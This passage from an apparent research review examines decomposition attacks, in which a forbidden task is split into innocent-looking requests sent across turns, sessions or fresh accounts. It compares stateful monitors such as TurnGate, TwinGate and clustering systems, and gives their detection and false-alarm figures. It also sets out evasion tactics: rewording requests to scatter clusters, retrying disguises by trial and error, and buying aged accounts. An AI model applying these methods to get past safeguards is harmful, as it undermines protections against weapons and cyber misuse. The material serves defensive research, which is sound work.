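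The trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and the models they used are now old. Physical ability is also only one of several obstacles. In a survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents judged that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely.

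Automation might eventually replace some of the manual skill. *BioAgent* (2026) describes a laboratory system that learns procedures from human teachers. The first protocol took 360 minutes of human participation and the second took 114, because the system could reuse 17 of the 24 skills it needed. But someone competent still had to be there to provide 180 accepted demonstrations for the first protocol and another 54 for the second. *LabVLA* (2026), a study of models that control laboratory robots, calls the gap between its test scores and a system one would trust with a real experiment "substantial". Robots have trouble with contamination and equipment drift, which simulations leave out.

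### Severity and execution cost

Safeguards could take execution cost into account by worrying most about threats that are both serious and easy to carry out. Chen and colleagues define

expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries it out, given the model's response,

and treat the probability as falling when the execution cost rises. A language model rated both severity and cost on five-point scales, and people checked a sample of the cost ratings.

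The tested models did almost the opposite. Among prompts of middling severity, one of OpenAI's open models complied with 34% of those in the lowest-cost category and none in the highest. Yet most real misuse attempts are low-cost. Harmful prompts in two large collections of real chatbot conversations had average costs of 1.35 and 1.13, while prompts in the standard safety benchmarks were on average about 1.5 times as costly. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) made a similar complaint, arguing that AI companies should give conventional terrorist threats about as much importance as chemical, biological and nuclear ones.

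This criticism may be weaker than it looks, because a five-point scale can't express how bad a catastrophe is. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people has an expected toll of ten deaths, the same as a plan that is certain to kill ten. But if the probability is multiplied by a severity score of at most 5, the first plan scores almost zero. A provider that firmly refuses such requests, even though they are hard to carry out, may be weighing them correctly.

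Chen and colleagues also looked for the cause inside a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when the model was inclined to refuse. The probe's signal rose from about 10 for the mildest prompts to about 80 for severe ones. Across the five levels of cost, it was high at both ends and low in the middle. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents severity but not cost. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that refusals do not rise steadily with cost, because the model might represent cost in activity that the probe was not trained to detect.

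Splitting exploits this without making the attack easier to carry out. Simple splitting cut the average rated cost from 1.41 for the original prompt to 0.56 per subtask. Someone who asks separately how to mix mortar, lay a brick and cut a beam has asked three easy questions, but building the house takes as much work as before.

### What better open-weight helpers change

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point has published a commentary arguing that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and that how readily the model complies determines the threat below that limit. Once an attacker has removed the refusals, only capability limits the threat. More capable open models might therefore remove two of the obstacles above, the difficulty of keeping track of dependent steps and the difficulty of knowing what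 is missing.

There is a good case that tasks that resist reduction now will become easier to reduce. UK AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, the best closed model can handle tasks only about 1.4 to 2 times as long as the best open one. Next year's open model may also get past an obstacle that stops this year's when it is used as the helper. Supporting software helps as well. In late 2024, the best outside software raised models' average success on a programming benchmark by almost 40%. And if recent models give sound advice even in reply to poor prompts, as Rodriguez and colleagues found, a helper needs less skill at writing them.

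However, the four-to-eight-month gap is for the strongest open models, and the largest of those need expensive hardware. An attacker who has to use a small model is further behind. General ability also doesn't guarantee skill at using advice, as the BountyBench results showed. Real attacks are also harder than benchmarks because a company may notice the attack and change its passwords, while a test environment stays the same.

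Better helpers will probably weaken both obstacles, most of all in software, where steps give fast feedback. But a better helper can also do more of the hard steps itself. Qwen3-235B, for example, gained nothing from GPT-5 on Brown and colleagues' biology questions. As helpers improve, reductions take less effort and the protected model adds less to them, unless it improves just as fast. A refusal then mostly delays the forbidden task, and by the British estimate the delay may be less than a year.

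### Four kinds of harm compared

The table applies the five properties to four kinds of harm. "Unmeasured" marks gaps in the evidence.

| | Cyber intrusion | Biological weapons | Fraud and persuasion | Illegal imagery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the output itself the harm? | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom | Yes, but a private tool may make the last change |
| Do others need the hard step? | Yes, especially defenders | Often; unmeasured for the most specialised steps | Yes, nearly everyone | Not the finished image; unmeasured for permitted steps |
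| Do steps depend on each other? | Strongly, with fast feedback | Strongly, with slow feedback | Little for one message; unmeasured for long deceptions | Little |
| Can a weak helper finish? | Sometimes; none to 7 of 9 candidates recovered | Partly; tested on questions and written plans | Usually for a message; tested only on simulated readers | Tested only on images of adults |
| What does execution take? | Access to a target; unmeasured against live defenders | Materials and laboratory work; obtaining materials unmeasured | Reaching people and collecting money; unmeasured | Very little |

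Fraud and persuasion look easiest to reduce to permitted tasks, because the text is ordinary and a single message has few steps to coordinate. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones, so a propagandist could ask a model only for accurate summaries and add the misleading context without its help. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* finds that generative AI sharply reduces the cost of persuasive content, but expects its effect on extremism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The remaining difficulty is reaching people and getting them to act, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences there, in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

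Biological weapons look the hardest to reduce to permitted tasks, mainly because of the work that remains after a model has answered the questions. That ranking relies heavily on one trial of novices using models from 2025, and a trained biologist would find the work easier. Cyber intrusion falls somewhere in the middle. Compared with the other tasks, its hard steps are more often requested for innocent reasons and it requires less physical work, so the main obstacle is managing a long sequence of steps against a system that may respond. Better agents are more likely to weaken that obstacle than any other.

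It is hard to tell whether illegal imagery resists cheap reduction. Its execution cost is close to zero and providers have strong reasons to refuse it outright, so the cost of a reduction depends almost entirely on what private tools can do. Researchers can't measure what those tools can do by making the images, because that is a crime, and results for images of adults may not carry over.

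## Detecting a split task when requests can be linked

A teacher who compared the pupil's two chats would probably recognise the fence exercise. Stateful safeguards are designed to make that comparison automatically. They depend on the service being able to link related requests, and attackers can try to prevent this by using unlinkable accounts.

Suppose the homework tool stores the text of every request and groups the requests by pupil account. A small classifier scores how much each new request looks like part of a set exercise. A question about the peak of a curve gets a low score, since many pupils ask it for other reasons. Once an account has several requests with middling scores, the tool shows them together to a larger language model, which judges whether they make up an exercise the teacher has set. If they do, the tool withholds its next answer or suspends the account.

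Real designs differ at every step. Some store both requests and replies, while others store only numerical summaries. They may group requests by conversation, account or apparent purpose. Some act before the critical answer is sent, and others only afterwards.

### What a record of each user adds

Brown and colleagues tested how well a detector can tell pieces of forbidden questions from pieces of permitted ones. The forbidden questions came from their uplift experiments, and the permitted ones came from the WMDP test, whose questions commercial models almost always answer. The same small helper split the questions in both sets into pieces.

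They report the results as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen unsafe request a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

| Detector | What it reads | Jailbreaks | Split requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, a standard filter | One request | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| The same filter, trained on the attack | One request | 0.89 | 0.76 |
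| The trained filter | A user's record | – | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | One request | – | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | A user's record | – | 0.86 |

The standard filter did little better than guessing on split requests. Training it on a fifth of the actual attack data improved it, but a real defender would not have such data when a new attacker appears.

Each user's record holds up to 30 requests, the ones the small trained filter scored as most harmful among the 10 to 400 the user had sent. Using the record helped the filter only slightly. The larger model was worse than the filter at judging single requests but much better at judging records, presumably because it can reason about how several requests fit together. Mixing in harmless requests weakens detection, especially if the record holds only the latest requests.

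This test was harder than real use in one respect, because the safe requests were also about hazardous science, while most chatbot requests are not.

An AUC also doesn't show how many honest users a detector would flag. When Brown and colleagues set the record-based detector to catch 90% of attackers, only 13% to 19% of the users it flagged were attackers. That share falls as attackers become rarer, and they are probably much rarer in real traffic than in the test.

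### False alarms among a million users

Suppose a service has a million users, 100 of whom are attackers. Its detector catches 90% of attackers and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it flags one honest user in a hundred. It therefore flags 90 attackers and 1% of the other 999,900 users, which is 9,999 people. The share of flagged users who are attackers is

90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%,

or about one in 112. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flagged account, the whole list would take about 840 hours.

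For half of the flagged users to be attackers, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one in 11,000 honest users. A second check can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 81 attackers and 100 honest users would remain flagged. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a language model will often flag the same penetration testers that a classifier does.

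The harm also depends on what the service does to the accounts it flags. Banning all 10,089 accounts would be indefensible, but asking their owners to verify their identity might be acceptable. OpenAI's staged account reviews are one way to use a detector whose flags are usually wrong.

### Reading a conversation as it grows

Requests are easiest to link when they come from a single conversation. In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor, a language model that reviews the user's requests so far each time a new one arrives. It does not read the replies. If the homework tool answers the question about curves with "see chapter 4", the pupil learns very little, but the monitor receives the same input as if the tool had given the formula.

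Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, present a monitor called TurnGate that reads the whole conversation and the draft of the next reply before the user gets it. For a harmful goal g, they define the critical turn as

t* = the first turn at which the conversation, including the draft reply, contains enough for a capable person to achieve g.

If the pupil asks both fence questions in one chat, t* is the second turn. An ideal monitor allows the first reply and blocks the second.

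To train TurnGate, the researchers had an automated attacker pursue 400 harmful aims in chemistry and cybersecurity, and recorded the turn, t*, at which each attempt had gathered enough to achieve its aim. They paired these conversations with others that used similar technical terms for innocent purposes, 8,000 of each kind. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, first on the correct decision at each turn and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for blocking at t* and penalised it for blocking too early, too late or without cause. The table gives percentages of conversations in the test set.

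| Monitor | Innocent, passed | Harmful, missed | Harmful, blocked early | Harmful, blocked at t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reading replies | 82.6 | 78.7 | 7.3 | 13.9 |
| Sequential monitor with GPT-5.2 | 64.8 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 84.0 | 37.9 | 27.8 | 34.3 |
| TurnGate | 83.4 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 |

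TurnGate stopped 82% of the harmful conversations in time, half of them earlier than necessary. Blocking an attacker early does no harm, but Shen and colleagues penalise early blocks because an honest user might have opened with the same questions.

The TurnGate paper attributes much of the improvement to reading the replies, but the table gives only limited support for this. GPT-5.2 missed more attacks when it read the replies than when it worked as a sequential monitor without them, though it also blocked fewer innocent conversations. Training on the critical turn may matter more. Testing a version of TurnGate trained without replies would settle the question, but the main results do not include one.

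Such training also transfers poorly between subjects. TurnGate missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks after training only on chemistry, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity. A provider would probably need examples of attacks in every field it wanted to protect.

A monitor can also judge a reply after the user has received it. The defence in *THRD* (2026) does this and uses the verdict at the next turn, on the reasoning that one partly helpful answer rarely completes an attack but may reveal where the conversation is heading. This does not delay the reply, but a verdict at the third turn would come too late to stop the pupil, who needs nothing more after the second formula.

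*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studies picture stories that are hateful as a whole but whose separate images look harmless. It recommends checking the accumulated requests before generating each new image. In its tests, this caught most hateful stories with very few false alarms. Only a provider with the full session can run this check, so a platform where people later share the finished story has to judge the story itself.

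### Finding earlier requests with the same purpose

A pupil who opens a new chat for each question escapes a monitor that reads only one conversation at a time. Rereading the pupil's whole history would be slow, and it might be too long for the monitor's input. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang, Shi and Yu therefore search the history for relevant requests and show only those to a judge.

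The search uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Ordinary embeddings mostly reflect the topic, so a question about the area of a rectangle and a question about the peak of a curve might have quite different vectors, even though both help solve the fence exercise. Liao and colleagues trained a small embedding model on pairs of requests from the same split task so that it would give such requests similar vectors.

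Their model, given one piece of a task it had not seen before, found 76.6% of the other pieces among its ten nearest matches. A general-purpose model more than 25 times larger found 71.9%. After another model reworded the requests, the figures fell to 64.9% and 58.8%.

The judge then reads the new request with its nearest matches. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the share of harmful requests it recognised rose from 52.1% with one match to 74.1% with five. When the researchers supplied five true pieces of the same task, it recognised 76.8%, so a better search would probably have added little. Most of the remaining misses were errors by the judge. Qwen3-14B, a larger judge, recognised only 58.5% because it was less likely to label a task harmful.

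About 91% of the requests that Qwen3-8B flagged with five matches were harmful. This share would be much lower in ordinary traffic. If the test contained equal numbers of harmful and innocent requests, for example, the figures would imply a false-alarm rate of about 7%. At that rate, with one harmful request in 10,000, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

Liao and colleagues also hid the pieces among 50,000 real requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The nearest match belonged to the right task 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% when they added, for each piece, five requests that were close in meaning but served other purposes. After they added 24 competing tasks as well, the five embedding models they tested got the nearest match right for only 51% to 62% of harmful pieces, compared with 88% to 96% of benign ones. The number of other requests mattered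 less than how closely some of them resembled the attacker's, so similar benign requests help to hide an attacker even when the service keeps every request.

### Blocking on resemblance alone

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each new request with all earlier requests from all users, without using a judge or account data. The system gives every request two vectors, one for its literal meaning and one for its purpose. If a request nearly repeats an earlier one, it gets the same decision. Otherwise, the system blocks it if its purpose vector is close to that of any earlier request.

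This is less drastic than it sounds, because two requests should be close only if they share a harmful purpose. When training the purpose vectors, the researchers pulled the pieces of each harmful task together and pushed ordinary requests away from them, but did not pull ordinary requests towards each other.

TwinGate blocked at least one piece of 77% of the harmful tasks that were not in the training data, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of ordinary requests. The first piece of a new task usually gets through because there is nothing for it to match. On average, the first block came at position 2.65, so an attacker would get one or two answers before it. Requiring three matches instead of one moved the average first block to position 4.11 and cut the share of tasks caught to 51%.

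At a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per request, someone who sent 500 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block if errors were independent. In practice, the errors probably fall mostly on people who work on sensitive subjects, so many users would never see one and some would see them often.

The 600-task comparison by Liao and colleagues suggested that the answers that get through may be more useful when the protected model is larger. However, the larger models refused slightly more of the pieces. Qwen3-0.6B at least partly refused 1.4% of them, compared with 5.3% for Qwen3-32B. The figures for the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models were 5.4% and 14.1%.

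The same researchers also tested the effect of size in small models they trained. They took 100 how-to instructions, had a model break each into supporting facts, and put the facts but not the instructions into the training text. Models with wider layers assigned the missing instructions a higher probability, as we would expect if they were better at piecing facts together.

But larger models predict most text better, so the experiment needed a control, and the researchers used 100 other instructions. The gap between the two sets grew with model size, but the training text included the supporting facts for both, so the gap can't show that the facts caused the improvement. Instructions whose facts were left out would have been a better control. The comparison of full-size models is stronger evidence that a missed request will do more harm as models improve.

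### Clustering requests from many accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, group requests by content across accounts and use a judge to read the suspicious groups. For each new request, their system takes four steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the agent's work so far, and scores them from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness.
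2. An embedding model turns the same text into a vector. The system adds it to the cluster with the nearest centre, or starts a new cluster if none is near enough.
3. The cluster keeps its suspicious entries, without duplicates, in order of their scores.
4. If the new request is suspicious, or the highest scores in the cluster add up to enough, a language model reads the top entries together and decides whether to refuse the request.

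If 100,000 transcripts form 1,000 clusters, comparing a request only with the cluster centres takes 1,000 comparisons instead of 100,000. Because the last step rarely runs, about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

The test attack used tasks from hacking competitions. A helper described each subtask as ordinary engineering work and gave it to a separate GPT-5.2 agent. The system saw only what those agents did. The researchers mixed these transcripts with 10 or 100 times as many ordinary ones. An attack counted as caught if the system refused any of its requests.

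With 10 times as much ordinary traffic, the system caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.35% to 3.09% of ordinary conversations. The standard monitor alone caught 75.0%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.72%. With 100 times as much, the system caught 65.8% and the standard monitor 55%, both with a false-alarm rate of 1.47%. Most of the detection therefore still came from scoring requests one at a time. The benefit of linking is clearer in the false alarms. To catch 85% of attacks in the heavier traffic, the standard monitor had to interrupt 9.01% of ordinary conversations, and the system 4.30%.

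The ordinary traffic came from coding and web-browsing agents, so it probably contained few professional security testers. Those testers are the honest users whose requests are most likely to resemble the attack, so the false-alarm rate for them could be much higher than 4%.

Six people then attacked the system for two months, with access to its internal scores. They found that renaming files, or using different words for the same job, could scatter an attack over neighbouring clusters, so the researchers had the system check a set of related clusters for each request. To their surprise, it also helped catch jailbreaks, because the attackers kept trying variants of the same trick under different user names. The chance of a flag kept rising as evidence accumulated from other sessions, but levelled off within a single long conversation.

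### Comparing the designs

The table shows the best single setting described for each design, or the heavier traffic in the case of clustering.

| Design | How it links requests | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential monitor, as tested by Shen and colleagues | Same conversation | 59% of conversations | 35% of similar-looking innocent conversations |
| TurnGate | Same conversation, with replies | 82% of conversations | 17% of similar-looking innocent conversations |
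| Search and judge, *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* | Similar purpose, then a judge | 74% of harmful requests | About 9% of flags |
| TwinGate | Similar purpose | 77% of tasks | Under 0.2% of requests |
| Clustering, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | Similar content, then a judge | 66% of attacks | 1.5% of ordinary conversations |

These figures don't show that TwinGate is the best design. Shen and colleagues chose innocent conversations that resembled the attacks, while the ordinary requests in the TwinGate test covered all kinds of subjects. TwinGate's rate is also per request, and a conversation contains many requests.

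The tests also use different definitions of catching an attack. For TwinGate and the clustering system, blocking one request is enough, even if the attacker already has the important answers or doesn't need the missing one. For TurnGate, a block doesn't count if it comes after the critical turn.

The same design can look much worse under different test conditions. When Sun, Li and colleagues tested a sequential monitor, it wrongly blocked more than 10% of ordinary requests. But their test stream mixed all users' requests together, and Yueh-Han and colleagues had designed the monitor for one conversation at a time. To rank the designs, researchers would have to run them all on the same traffic, including requests from honest specialists, and count how many forbidden tasks an attacker could still finish.

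### What the service has to keep

Storing the text takes little space. If each request is about 1,000 tokens long, 30 requests take up roughly 120 kilobytes, so 30 requests from each of a million users would fit in 120 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold. Searching millions of requests before every reply takes more computing resources. TwinGate can hold up to six million requests in the memory of one 40-gigabyte graphics processor, and slows down sharply at seven million. At 1,000 requests a second, the rate in the researchers' storage test, six million requests arrive in 100 minutes.

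Sun, Li and colleagues extend this by merging similar old requests into one entry. Detection remained nearly as good when the database had room for only a quarter of the traffic, but got noticeably worse at 15%. At a quarter, the same processor would cover almost seven hours of traffic. Covering thirty days would take about 108 processors for each of TwinGate's two databases. A large company could afford that, and slower storage would reduce the number of processors needed.

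Privacy may be the more serious limit. A per-user record of the most suspicious requests is small, but it will tend to contain what people least want a company to keep, such as questions about drugs, weapons or an illness. Designs with a judge need the original text, so the service can't discard it after computing a vector. Liao and colleagues say that a provider would need rules on consent, retention and access before using their method. They also say that the system might block honest people by combining unrelated past requests into an apparently harmful plan.

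Another problem with linking requests by content is that whether the service answers one person may depend on what strangers have asked. If TwinGate blocks a request because it resembles an earlier one, the user may not know what the earlier request was, and the service could hardly show it to them.

Shorter retention would reduce these risks, but it would also limit detection. If a service deletes its records after 30 days, it cannot compare questions an attacker sends five weeks apart.

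## What changes when attackers use fresh accounts and retry

Keeping records longer does not help a service that can't tell which records come from the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, by Sun and colleagues, is about an attacker who sends each piece of a task through a different account, combines the answers privately, and retries any piece the service blocks.

### Two worlds with the same records

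Sun and colleagues distinguish linkable groups from access coalitions. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example through an account, an internet address or their timing. An access coalition is a party that can pool all the answers it receives. An attacker with four unconnected accounts is one coalition spread over four linkable groups, while pupils who share a school login are many coalitions in one group.

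Suppose the homework tool gets a question about the area of a three-sided pen from one account and a question about the peak of a curve from another. Either the pupil with the fence exercise opened both accounts, or two pupils who have never met are revising different chapters. The wording, accounts and times are identical in both cases, so any rule the tool applies to its records will make the same decisions, even though someone solves the exercise only in the first case. If the tool blocks the second question, it can't find out afterwards whether it stopped a cheat or an honest pupil.

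Better analysis of the same records doesn't close this gap, because Sun and colleagues prove that anything the service computes from the requests, including risk scores, embeddings and draft replies, looks the same in both worlds. A monitor that reads replies, such as TurnGate, can assess what the service has revealed but not who has it. The service needs information beyond these records to tell the worlds apart, such as proof of identity or evidence of how people used the answers.

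### The cost of stopping a single attempt

A service that can't identify the attacker can still block some requests for a needed piece, but this also blocks honest users who want the same thing. Suppose that in a given month nine honest pupils ask for the area formula and forty ask about the peak of a curve. The cheat asks for both. The tool can be certain of stopping the cheat if it blocks all ten requests for the area formula, nine of which are honest. Blocking the other piece would turn away forty honest pupils, so nine is the fewest the tool can turn away and still be certain of stopping the cheat.

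The tool could also toss a weighted coin once and block all ten requests with probability one third. It would then stop the cheat a third of the time and block three honest requests on average. No rule does better, because the cheat's request is equally likely to be any of the ten, so the expected number of honest requests blocked is always nine times the chance of blocking the cheat's.

For many tasks, Sun and colleagues add up the cost of the cheapest piece of each. The lowest success rate to which the service can hold an attacker is

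success = max{0, 1 − B/D},

where B is the expected number of matched benign requests that the service blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to disrupt every task. In the paper's main data, D is 1,998 out of 11,393 matched benign requests, or 17.5%. A service willing to block only 1% of them, about 114, would leave the attacker a 94% chance of success.

This is the best case for the defender because it assumes the service knows exactly which piece each request is for and which pieces make up each forbidden task.

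### Why familiar users help

The calculation changes if honest users keep coming back. Suppose a maths club asks about areas every week from the same account, while the cheat uses a new one. The tool can then let the club through and block new accounts, though this will occasionally block an honest newcomer.

In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tested, all the matched benign requests for a given piece came from one stable group, and the service could stop every one-attempt attack by blocking about 0.80% of those requests. In the least favourable, each honest job came from a new account, and the service had to block the full 17.5%. The requests were the same in both cases, so the difference was due entirely to who appeared to be sending them.

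Real traffic presumably lies in between. The researchers divided the honest requests among recognisable groups in 800 random ways and applied a rule that blocks newcomers. With 1% of matched benign requests blocked, the attacker's median success rate was 80%, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 36% to 91%. A provider that doesn't know how its honest customers are grouped would therefore have trouble predicting its security.

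### What retries do to the calculation

If the attacker can try each piece up to R times, the service has to block all R attempts to stop the attacker. Honest users who run into the same block also try again, so each generates R blocked requests instead of one.

Let d be the share of honest jobs that the service must block completely to disrupt every task, and let x be the probability that it does so. For each honest job that arrives, the service blocks Rdx requests on average, out of 1 + (R − 1)dx sent. If β is the share of honest requests it may block, then

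β = Rdx / (1 + (R − 1)dx).

Solving for x and subtracting it from 1 gives the attacker's success rate,

success = 1 − β / (d[R − (R − 1)β]),

or zero if this is negative. The table sets β at 1%. It uses d = 0.0506, which matches the median of the random groupings, and d = 0.0080 for the arrangement with stable groups.

| Attempts per piece | Success, median grouping | Success, stable groups | Honest jobs blocked completely |
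|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | 0% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 37.1% | 0.50% |
| 5 | 96.0% | 74.8% | 0.20% |
| 16 | 98.75% | 92.1% | 0.06% |

The last column shows why success rises. With sixteen attempts, a 1% cap on blocked requests lets the service turn away only one honest job in about 1,600, because each job it turns away uses up sixteen blocks. If the provider instead limited the share of honest jobs that fail completely, the formula would become 1 − f/d, where f is that share. Success would then stay at 80.2% however often the attacker retries. Sun and colleagues also derive this version. Counting jobs seems at least as sensible as counting requests, since a user who gets the same refusal five times has lost only one piece of help.

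A more serious problem with retries is that a real service may not block all of them. It has to recognise a reworded request as the same request, and the attacker can see which versions get through. Suppose each piece can have several disguises, which vary the wording, the timing or the age of the account. If the best disguise for piece i passes with probability rᵢ, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting every piece within R attempts is the product over all pieces of

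1 − (1 − rᵢ)^R.

If a task is split into four pieces and the disguise for each piece works half the time, an attacker who tries each piece once succeeds 6% of the time, but one who can try each piece five times succeeds 88% of the time. The service can prevent this only by blocking at least one piece every time, in every disguise, which would also deny that piece to honest users who need it.

The attacker doesn't need to know the best disguise in advance. In a simulation, attackers used Thompson sampling, a standard method for finding the best of several options by trial and error. They learned only whether the service had allowed or blocked each request. Their median success rate across 3,072 simulated conditions was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who stuck to one disguise. The simulated service didn't change in response to failed attempts, which favored the attackers.

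An attacker can also acquire familiarity. If old accounts get through more often than new ones, an attacker will learn this through repeated trials. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a survey of the trade in online accounts, reports that sellers already offer accounts they have aged for this purpose.

### 491 refused tasks

To test these results, Sun and colleagues wrote synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks with automatic tests. Two DeepSeek models refused all 491 tasks in the main set. The helper, Qwen3.5-35B with its refusals removed, wrote one plan per task and sent each piece to the protected service once. The resulting programs passed every test for 262 tasks (53%).

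The researchers attribute the other 229 failures to code that didn't work or didn't fit together, so refusals of the pieces were not the main obstacle. About 86% of the pieces passed their tests. With an average of 4.4 pieces per task, about 51% of tasks would be completed if pieces failed independently, which is close to the actual figure. An attacker who could request a faulty piece again would probably complete many more tasks.

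To create the honest traffic, AI models rewrote each piece as a request from an ordinary setting. The researchers kept a request only if the service's answer passed the same tests as the attacker's piece. The main data contain the 91 tasks for which every piece had at least ten such requests. They also include 1.5 million unrelated requests, mostly from real chatbot conversations, to measure how often a defence disturbs other users.

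A defence could block at most 1% of the matched benign requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones. The researchers tuned each defence on separate tasks, then tested it on 20 families of related tasks and on 11 further families unlike those used for tuning. The table gives percentages for attackers with one attempt per piece.

| Defence | Attack success | Matched benign requests blocked | Attack success, new families | Matched benign requests blocked, new families |
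|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Clustering with a judge | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Running summary with a judge | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
| Judge given task descriptions | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| Matching to known pieces | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Exact record of all traffic | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

No defence both kept to the caps and greatly reduced success. TwinGate and the clustering system blocked nothing because, during tuning, the researchers found no useful setting that kept false blocks low enough. The running summary's results on the new families look excellent, but it also blocked nearly two thirds of the honest requests.

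These results are poor evidence about the practical designs. Four of the defences used a small judge model, with two billion parameters, that read only the first 400 characters of each request. The matched benign requests typically ran to more than 6,000 characters and began with a long block of background, so the judge almost never reached the question. The researchers' version of TwinGate read an even smaller share of each request, and it still had no usable setting after they repaired it. A stronger judge that read whole requests might get better results than those in the table.

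The exact record avoids this criticism because it is given the correct label for each request's purpose. It tracks which pieces the service has given to anyone and blocks the one that would complete a task. This blocks every attack, but also about 22% of the matched benign requests. Keeping a separate record for each account blocks no benign requests, but lets every attack that uses fresh accounts succeed. A better judge can't remove this trade-off because the labels are already correct.

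Whether 22% is too much depends on whether the disruption is averaged over all honest traffic or measured for the users it affects. In one of the test streams, matched benign requests made up only 0.061% of honest traffic. Blocking a quarter of them would disrupt about 155 honest requests in a million, which many providers would accept to prevent a serious harm. Sun and colleagues object that such averages understate the burden, because the 155 would mostly come from the same few professions, whose members would find the service unreliable for their work.

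The experiments also show the effect of retries without the accounting issue. One set-up favoured the defender, to check that the benchmark could register a successful defence. In that set-up, matching requests to known pieces stopped every one-attempt attack within the caps, but allowing one retry raised the attack success rate to 99%.

Having fewer benign requests helped the defender somewhat. When the new families had only as many matched benign requests as attack requests, the running summary limited attackers' success to 40% with one attempt and 84% with five. This fits the earlier argument that a task is harder to reduce if few other people need one of its steps.

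### How anonymous are fresh accounts?

The theorems assume exchangeability, which means nothing the service can see makes the attacker's request more suspicious than an honest request for the same piece. The experiments enforce this by rotating which request is the attacker's while keeping everything the service can see the same, so they can't show how often the assumption holds in real traffic.

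Spreading requests across many accounts fails to hide some large operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in one case, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

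But these accounts sent more than 16 million exchanges, an average of nearly 700 each. Someone who splits a single task might send four requests from four accounts and never return, which leaves much less evidence linking the accounts. Accounts are also available in bulk. In the same episode, one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

The theorems also assume a fixed list of pieces for each task. An attacker who can split a task differently has options that D leaves out, so in this respect the formula makes the defense look stronger than it is.

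### What a fresh account costs

Since the service can't recognise the attacker from the requests, it can try to make each new account expensive. The attacker's total spending depends on both the price of an account and how often the service blocks attempts. Suppose a task needs four pieces, every attempt uses a new account costing p dollars, and an attempt passes with probability r. The attacker needs 4/r accounts on average and spends an average of 4p/r dollars.

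If accounts cost 26 cents each and the provider blocks half of all attempts, the attacker spends about $2, compared with $320 if accounts cost $40. To make the attacker spend $320 on 26-cent accounts, the provider would have to block all but one attempt in about 300, and it would block honest newcomers who asked for the same pieces just as often. A higher account price therefore lets the provider impose the same cost on attackers while blocking fewer people.

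The 26 cents is a real price for one part of an account, which is passing a text-message check with someone else's phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge for this. Over the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. In the researchers' trials with fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from whether the seller used physical SIM cards, since many platforms can recognise and reject virtual numbers.

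Stricter phone checks raise the price of an account only modestly. The social network X requires users to have a phone number from a trusted carrier before they can rate its Community Notes. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of how someone might manipulate those notes, estimates that such an account costs about $3 a month.

In the retry tests by Sun and colleagues, an attacker who could try each piece up to five times used an average of 3.5 accounts per task with no defence, and 5.4 against the defence that blocked the most. Phone checks for 5.4 accounts would cost about $1.40 at the American price and $27 at the Japanese one. These figures exclude the cost of a payment card and matching billing address, which AI companies may also require.

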